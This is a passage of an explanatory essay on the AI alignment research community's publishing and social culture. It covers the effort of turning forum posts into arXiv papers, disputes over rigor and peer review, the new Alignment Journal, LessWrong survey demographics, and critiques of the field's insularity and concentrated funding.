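Few authors had a supervisor or a conference deadline to make them write a paper. A 2022 LessWrong post urged them to put their better work on arXiv anyway, because machine learning researchers would find it more easily and be more comfortable citing it, and each citation would bring in more readers. According to the post, submission took less than an hour if everything went well. One commenter, who had written evidence summaries for governments and companies, said the summaries had almost always left out work that was missing from Google Scholar and similar databases.

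Other commenters described what it had cost them:

| Work | Effort to convert | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant's post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once people aim at it | About 100 hours, shared among several people | Accepted; 57 citations |
| Issa Rice's post on why people work on agent foundations | 89 hours logged by Rice, plus 20 to 60 by a colleague | Accepted; less attention |
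| Neel Nanda's post on how a small network suddenly learns a task | About $200 for typesetting | Rejected twice |
| Byrnes's series on brain-like AI | Paid help with conversion | Rejected; he put it on another archive |

Rice had spent perhaps 20 hours writing the original post. The colleague had guessed that converting it took another 100 hours and was surprised that the total was nearer 150, almost a month of full-time work. Some of that time went into further writing, figures and citations, which improved the work. The colleague saw no intellectual value in adopting a more scholarly style or struggling with page margins.

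Nanda first printed his post to a PDF, and arXiv's moderators rejected it as a "blog post". They also rejected a properly typeset version, without explanation. One researcher, who reported that an arXiv moderator had liked the content, thought the format was probably to blame. But another commenter had 28 papers on the site, had never had a problem, and usually spent less than 15 minutes on a submission. The main difference may have been that this commenter was already writing papers and didn't have to convert forum posts.

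Getting a paper onto arXiv was likely to be harder for beginners. A first-time author without a university email address might need an established author to vouch for them. One commenter advised against submitting anything that had taken less than 300 hours, and warned that a person's first research project usually wouldn't be good enough. Another thought almost any alignment post with more than 100 karma on LessWrong would be accepted, but most newcomers didn't reach that threshold either. It made more sense for them to try a paper after a few successful posts. arXiv papers also weren't peer reviewed, so converting a post could bring a larger audience but not the expert criticism that many authors wanted.

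### The argument over rigor

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who had recently joined Cambridge's faculty, published a post in September 2022 that led to a discussion of the field's standards. Critics in the comments said alignment researchers had no agreed way to recognize good work, so people could value work for the researcher's personality or for impressive-looking mathematics.

Votes can be a poor guide to whether a mathematical post is correct. Most readers can't check a difficult proof, but they may still vote for it because it looks serious or because they trust the author. The problem is worse because a handful of people wrote much of the theoretical research and many of the examples from which newcomers learned what research should look like. Applied work is easier for readers to check. Anyone who doubted the logit lens, for example, could open nostalgebraist's notebook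 and run it on another sentence.

Turner's case suggests that agreed standards would solve only part of the problem. His power-seeking theorems met the standards of a major conference, but he still decided that they had little to do with alignment. Alignment researchers disagreed more deeply about which proofs were worth having than about what makes a proof correct.

Defenders of the Forum's looser style pointed out that nobody yet knew which approach would work. Kirchner and colleagues thought the field's exploratory state might be a strength, because a field that settles on one approach too early can become rigid. This is a good defense of publishing speculation, but it doesn't answer the critics' question of how a reader should tell a promising speculation from a confident mistake.

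Some researchers also doubted that academic review was any better. A physicist recalled that the reviewers of several papers had made only one useful comment, which pointed out a typo in an equation. Their other comments were about whether the work deserved to be published. Someone who had published in specialized health security journals had received better feedback from informal discussion of AI safety ideas than from those journals. A supporter of formal review agreed that private comments on a draft could be as good as a journal's, but did not agree that comments on the Forum usually were.

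Newcomers rarely had colleagues to comment on their work in private, so they had more to gain from formal review. The physicist later became more favorable to peer review, partly because someone asked to review a particular piece of work would have a reason to give it more effort than a public post usually gets.

### From a proposed journal to a real one

People had been suggesting a specialist journal for years. *Idea*, an early proposal for an open-access journal of AI safety, lists several objections: preprints might be good enough, readers could usually judge an article's quality by reading it, and reviewing would take researchers away from research. A regular list of recommended preprints might provide most of the benefit. One to three volunteers could probably run the journal, though.

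Adam Shimi argued this more fully in *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* (January 2021). Shimi wrote that it was hard to persuade machine learning conferences to accept some important work, such as *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which is about how training can produce a system with goals of its own. If a conference did accept an alignment paper, its reviewers probably wouldn't focus on what alignment researchers cared about. The papers that passed review were scattered across many venues.

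One commenter mentioned an existing journal on artificial general intelligence, which did not seem an encouraging example. Shimi hadn't known about it, and asked whether it would make sense to start by giving safety researchers public feedback. The commenter thought this would be particularly valuable for newcomers and was willing to try it. Shimi, Collman and Perret began their trial of in-depth reviews the following month.

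A journal finally began to take shape in 2026. *An Alignment Journal* describes feedback on informally published research as "extremely uneven and illegible" and notes that experts get little credit for providing it. The founders plan to pay reviewers and publish their names. Reviewers will also write an abstract for each accepted paper, so that readers get an independent account. If the reviewers understood the paper, this would address the problem with Kokotajlo's post, where the most useful criticism was deep in a comment thread.

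The founders have since set up *The Alignment Journal* with eight senior editors and seven advisers. Jess Riedel, who had helped compile the bibliography that Kirchner and colleagues extended, is a managing editor. Christiano is an adviser, and the editors include Vanessa Kosoy, who works on infra-Bayesianism, and academics from MIT, Stanford and University College London. A senior editor usually recruits another editor to run a paper's review, and the full board hears appeals. Papers under review appear on the journal's website, where people can volunteer to review them.

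The editors want claims that would still matter if every particular model, dataset and benchmark disappeared. A theorem would qualify, and so would "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". They judge papers on three things:

- *Correctness.* Proofs must be valid, methods rigorous and arguments sound, and authors must present serious caveats prominently.
- *Insight.* The paper must improve people's understanding of intelligent systems. It need not be new in the strict sense, and a good synthesis of existing work can qualify.
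- *Value.* For at least some alignment researchers, it should be the most valuable thing they could read at that moment.

Turner's paper fits the journal's scope exactly, though under the third criterion, the editors would have asked whether it mattered. They would probably have rejected the original logit lens post, because they turn down interpretability results that report what someone found in a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. The journal would then have missed one of the Forum's most widely used ideas, at least in its first form, so it is better suited to testing ideas than to replacing the Forum as the place where they first appear.

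Philosophical work remains a difficult case. When a commenter on *An Alignment Journal* asked whether the journal would consider very speculative philosophy, the founders called this a big question and asked for examples of suitable papers. The journal's published scope includes moral philosophy, but the editors turn away essays that set out an agenda or a position without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Much of the Forum's theoretical writing consists of such essays.

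When *The Alignment Journal* announced its editors, it was accepting papers by invitation and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. It does not seem to have announced the opening since then. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the first year. Authors must normally put their paper on arXiv or one of four other archives before submitting it, so someone starting from a Forum post will still have to turn it into a paper.

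## How closed the community was, and to whom

Critics of the alignment community often call it insular. They may mean that its members came from a narrow part of society, that they wrote in a private vocabulary, that they ignored what other fields already knew, or that they depended on a few funders and friends. Peter Hase's complaint about membership covered more than one of these. Each criticism needs a separate answer because one can be true without the others. For example, a group of very similar people can still read widely.

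### Who used LessWrong

LessWrong's users have surveyed themselves on and off since 2009, but few people responded in the years when the Forum mattered most to newcomers. The 2016 survey had 3,083 responses, the 2020 survey had 61, and the 2022 survey had 186. The organizer ran the 2022 survey in February 2023 and later regretted not advertising it on other sites. The organizer got three times as many responses the next year by advertising in several places. Astral Codex Ten, a related blog, drew 7,341 people to its own 2022 survey.

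The respondents in *2022 survey results* were 89% male and 83% white, and their average age was 30. About three-quarters lived in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. Some 59% worked with computers in some way, including 18% who worked on AI. With so few answers, the figure for men has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Self-selection is a bigger worry, since 172 of the 186 respondents answered in the first week and were presumably frequent visitors.

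Other surveys suggest that the skew was real. *EA Survey 2022* found that the effective altruism movement, which overlapped heavily with LessWrong, was 66% male and 76% white, so LessWrong seems to have been less diverse than the community closest to it. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* and found roughly nine men for every woman. Most were under 30, and only four called themselves conservative. But they recruited almost everyone by posting on LessWrong, so we can't use their results to describe researchers who avoided the site.

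A mostly male membership doesn't prove that anyone was turned away, and computing and engineering are mostly male too. But the survey suggests how a site could become narrow without rejecting people. The most common way respondents had found LessWrong was through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long piece of fan fiction by Yudkowsky, at 29%. Search engines accounted for 16% and friends for 14%. Readers who enjoyed the novel enough to follow its author to a website probably had other tastes in common.

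This may have affected the research. Berg and colleagues report that men and women in their sample held noticeably different views on basic questions, such as whether alignment research requires an engineering background. More than 55% of the sample wanted the field to be more multidisciplinary, but respondents expected their colleagues to be lukewarm. Newcomers from law or psychology might therefore have been more welcome than they or the people already in the field realized.

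### What machine learning researchers made of the arguments

In an essay summarized in *Asterisk Mag 08*, Sheon Han warned that insular jargon and repetition could make the rationalist blogosphere stagnate. Insiders had a good defense of the jargon, since Benja Fallenstein had opened the Forum's predecessor so that researchers could skip background their readers already shared, as specialists in any subject do. But skipping that background becomes a problem when they want to convince people who don't share it.

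Vael Gates and Collin Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, tested how well the community's introductions worked on outsiders. They picked authors at random from three leading machine learning conferences of 2021, and about 28 of them read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. The participants rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates and Burns combined the three ratings into one ranking:

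| Place | Author | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | *More is Different for AI* (introduction and first three posts) |
| 2 | Vael Gates | *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (talk) |
| 3 | Sam Bowman | *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* |
| 4 | John Schulman | *Frequent arguments about alignment* |
| 5 | Stuart Russell | *Of Myths and Moonshine* |
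| 6 | Paul Christiano | *Current work in AI Alignment* (talk) |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (talk) |

The bottom three were favorites among effective altruists, and Gates and Burns thought they were great. The participants wanted to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. Several disliked philosophical approaches and anything they considered speculative, which suggests they would not have liked the typical theoretical post on the Forum, though Gates and Burns didn't test one. The pieces they chose were short and mostly aimed at machine learning researchers, so the selection already favored the community. A piece from the Forum could still do well, since Schulman, then at OpenAI, had posted his there.

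The details of the ranking deserve little weight. Steinhardt's average score for being liked was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, and one reader calculated that a gap at least that large would occur about 29% of the time if the two were equally popular. Everyone also went through the material in the same order. Carlsmith, Cotra and Christiano came consecutively in the middle, so a bad reaction to Carlsmith's talk could have lowered the next two scores. Fatigue is a less likely explanation, because Gates's talk came straight after them, was the longest, and finished second.

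Readers of the LessWrong copy of the study argued about whether participants had objected to the style or the message. Steinhardt barely mentions alignment, and one commenter suspected that researchers simply liked safety arguments that left out the safety concerns. Gates's talk counts against this, as it is about existential risk throughout. Another commenter thought status explained most of the reaction, since people tend to call an idea deep when it comes from someone they respect and speculative when it doesn't. Participants could see who had written each piece, so the commenter suggested repeating the study with the names swapped. Gates agreed that status mattered but doubted there would be time or money to repeat the study.

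A third commenter proposed introducing the subject as uncontroversially as possible, so that researchers might accept the harder conclusions later, and mentioned a type of propaganda. The comment scared another reader, who wanted the community to choose arguments for their truth rather than their persuasiveness. That is a respectable reason for not copying Steinhardt, but it doesn't excuse writing that outsiders can't follow, since they can't check an argument they don't understand.

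Academics can be hard to follow too. One LessWrong reader complained of having trouble finding the main point in the abstract and introduction of a sociological study of AI safety that someone had shared on the site.

### A community that trains its own members

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) studied the field's epistemic culture, the set of habits by which a group decides what it knows. It examined four places where Ahmed and colleagues thought these habits formed: web forums and career advice (treated together), forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

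Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and decides on a career reducing the risks from AI. The student takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the forums in the evenings. At every stage the same community supplies the ideas, the friends and the advice about what to do next. Ahmed and colleagues argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge had become one process in which each strengthened the other, and that members then carried the results into companies, universities and government.

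In both the Berkeley distillation contest and the ELK contest, the community supplied the judges as well as the readings or the problem. The ELK contest was open to anyone and the Berkeley contest to any student, but neither offered a prize for arguing that the community was working on the wrong problem.

Much the same is true of a chemistry department, which teaches from its own textbooks, tests students on them and hires the best. Showing how people came to hold a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. Ahmed and colleagues wanted to understand the culture in order to evaluate its claims, but those claims have to be evaluated separately.

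Members also seem to have been less united than the phrase "epistemic community" implies. In Hendrix's (2024) interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed recalled meeting people in effective altruism merchandise who said they liked the community but didn't agree with all of its ideas. The editors of the special issue that included Ahmed's study told Hendrix that its papers had been hard to publish elsewhere, partly because earlier reviewers thought the papers were too negative about the people they described. The contributors ended up reviewing one another's work.

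### Known results and neighboring fields

In late 2025 the complaint about insularity appeared in the field's own press, when Transformer published *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a long account of how safety researchers built their own institutions outside universities. Transformer discloses in the article that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds much of the research it discusses. That gives readers reason to wonder what Transformer might leave out, but the article criticizes its funder's circle at length.

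David Krueger, by then at the University of Montreal, said most of his colleagues had until recently considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what you feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Professors who followed a link to an alignment post on LessWrong could also find posts on transhumanism, which added to this suspicion. Krueger had warned LessWrong users that some established researchers placed them on the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little but are most confident.

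Researchers in natural language processing complained more specifically that newcomers to interpretability ignored the main academic venues and so kept reinventing existing methods. Transformer gives no example, and the complaint is about a later wave of trainees, but readers can check a similar case from 2022.

John Wentworth's argument about decisions made with different information starts from the claim that a rule which no other rule beats must maximize some weighted total of its results across possible worlds. The statistician Abraham Wald proved theorems of this kind in the 1940s. Suppose there are two possible worlds, and three rules earn these amounts in them:

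| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 4 | 0 |
| Rule B | 0 | 4 |
| Rule C | 1 | 1 |

Neither A nor B beats C in both worlds, but tossing a coin to choose between A and B earns 2 on average in each world, which beats C's 1. No weights make C the best choice either. If the weights are *w* and 1 − *w*, C scores 1, A scores 4*w* and B scores 4(1 − *w*), and either A or B always scores at least 2. Wald's theorems extend this to far more complicated problems. The last step of Wentworth's argument, that the best overall rule also makes the best choice after each clue, is standard in textbooks on statistical decisions.

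Wentworth presumably knew this literature, since *Selection Theorems* treats such results as established, and was interested in what they implied about decisions spread across many people or machines. It would therefore be unfair to attribute the overlap to ignorance. But a beginner who knew only the Forum could easily have taken the result for a discovery, while someone who had taken a course in decision theory would have recognized it.

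Forum writers also borrowed from other fields more than their reputation suggests, as Wentworth did from biology, economics and physics. The gaps were often with more closely related fields. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analyzed 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that research on AI safety was largely separate from research on AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as bias. A handful of authors and papers connected the two, and the separation grew sharply when even a few of these were removed from the analysis. But both groups played a part in this separation, and the study covered conference papers rather than Forum posts, so the Forum can't have been the only cause.

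Krueger had asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. In a 2023 LessWrong post he reduced their answers to three:

- Everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.
- They didn't know how to write machine learning papers.
- They were too busy, and nobody wanted to.

These answers come from one person's summary of conversations, but they call for different responses. A co-author or a writing course could help people who don't know how to write a paper, and money or a deadline could help those who are too busy. Someone who already knows everybody worth talking to has no reason to want any of this help, and that answer best supports the charge of insularity.

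Working this way saved time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences took about three months, which at the frontier of AI was "like three years in the rest of the world". People who expected AGI within a couple of years saw little point in waiting for peer review, especially when overworked reviewers had begun delegating reviews to ChatGPT. According to Transformer, LessWrong and the Forum also offer detailed, good-faith discussion that is rare in traditional venues, and much of the work appears without a paywall.

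Because the community was closed, its work was checked less by people with no stake in the result. In a pilot study of ten published alignment papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The sample was so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie did all the coding alone. The study had no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers, so the gap may not be specific to alignment. Nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations.

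### Funders and friends

The field's dependence on a few donors is easier to document. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving alone had given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, and that a small circle of like-minded donors also paid for many of the training programs. Between 2020 and 2022 the sums were smaller, but the choice of donors was no wider. A newcomer could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, to Open Philanthropy or, for a few months in 2022, to the FTX Future Fund.

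Researchers, grant-makers and company staff also often lived and socialized together. Transformer gives the example of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Christiano, had come from OpenAI. At the time of the article, Christiano was working on AI safety for the US government and was married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR had also hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Transformer's sources said people generally handled such ties in good faith, and the Long-Term Future Fund's published disclosures support this.

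Friends tend to find the same ideas promising, even when they act in good faith. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Saphra and a co-author made a similar point about their academic colleagues in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Whether or not Hendrycks is right about interpretability, a researcher who agreed with him had few other funders to ask.

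The field's defenders can fairly answer that hardly anyone else was offering money. US government agencies had little interest in alignment, and people in a field as small as this one was in 2020 could not have avoided knowing their funders. Universities have the same problem of close personal ties on a larger scale, and academics often marry one another. Some of the money also went to outsiders. Ahmed told Hendrix that the FTX Future Fund had paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and that the professors thought of it as just another grant. This worried Ahmed because they hadn't asked what the money was meant to promote. It also means that a person could be funded without belonging to the community or sharing its ideas.

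Knowing people helped beginners most when teams were choosing among applicants. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to investigate a random person from the internet. Most employers do the same, and a good record of posts was one of the few things that could make an applicant less of an unknown.

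### Who gained from free access

The best defense of the two sites is that anyone could read everything on them and comment through LessWrong, for free and without a degree. A student who wanted to question a DeepMind researcher at a conference would have needed at least a plane ticket and a registration fee.

LessWrong did reach some of the people its openness was meant to help. In the 2022 survey, 22% of respondents had no degree beyond high school, though a fifth of all respondents were students, some of whom would soon graduate. Only 9% had a PhD. People with ordinary programming jobs outnumbered those working in AI by two to one. An open website was more useful than a graduate program to someone like Byrnes, who didn't want to move.

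Reading was much more common than writing. In a survey that probably over-represented active users, about 60% of respondents had never published a post and 28% had never commented. The sites were free, but contributors needed fluent English, free time, some mathematics and the courage to be wrong in public. Even the person who started the "dumb questions" thread in 2022, who had ample access, was afraid to ask.

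In-person contact seems to have brought in far more people than the websites did. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* includes a 2023 survey in which 329 people named, without prompting, the four things that had influenced them most. A university group appeared on 82 lists, 80,000 Hours on 66 and LessWrong on 12. These counts somewhat understate the websites' influence, because 37 people named Yudkowsky's writing, much of which they could have read there for free. But university groups can only help students whose university has one. The open sites were probably most valuable to people far from Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge, who would otherwise have had nothing and were the least likely to meet grant-makers socially.

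Experienced professionals from other fields could also find AI safety hard to enter. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people from law, technology, consulting and other fields, with an average of 15 years' experience. They called joining AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made. Thirteen people can't represent everyone who tried, but their accounts suggest that the field was still confusing to outsiders after it had courses, fellowships and job boards.

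### Into universities and companies

In *AI x-risk reduction*, in early 2021, Krueger explained why he chose a faculty job, arguing against the prevailing view that people worried about AI should work in industry. He estimated that a professor could produce about ten new researchers in five years, and someone at a company about three. Rohin Shah replied that good research would attract more people than mentoring would, and that students could get mentoring from ordinary PhD programs.

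The field has since grown. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* puts the number of people working full-time to reduce risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. This count is broader than the earlier figures for technical researchers. Saphra told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, which had plenty of students. Applications to MATS, the mentoring program formerly called SERI MATS, rose about twentyfold in three years, and by late 2025 the program was almost as hard to get into as Harvard.

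AI companies and well-funded nonprofits do a growing share of the work, because few universities can afford to train or even examine the largest models. This shift has made the field less dependent on one website and its culture, but it hasn't always made the research easier for outsiders to see. From about 2022, as OpenAI and DeepMind began to sell products, they restricted what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers and blog posts before release, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look.
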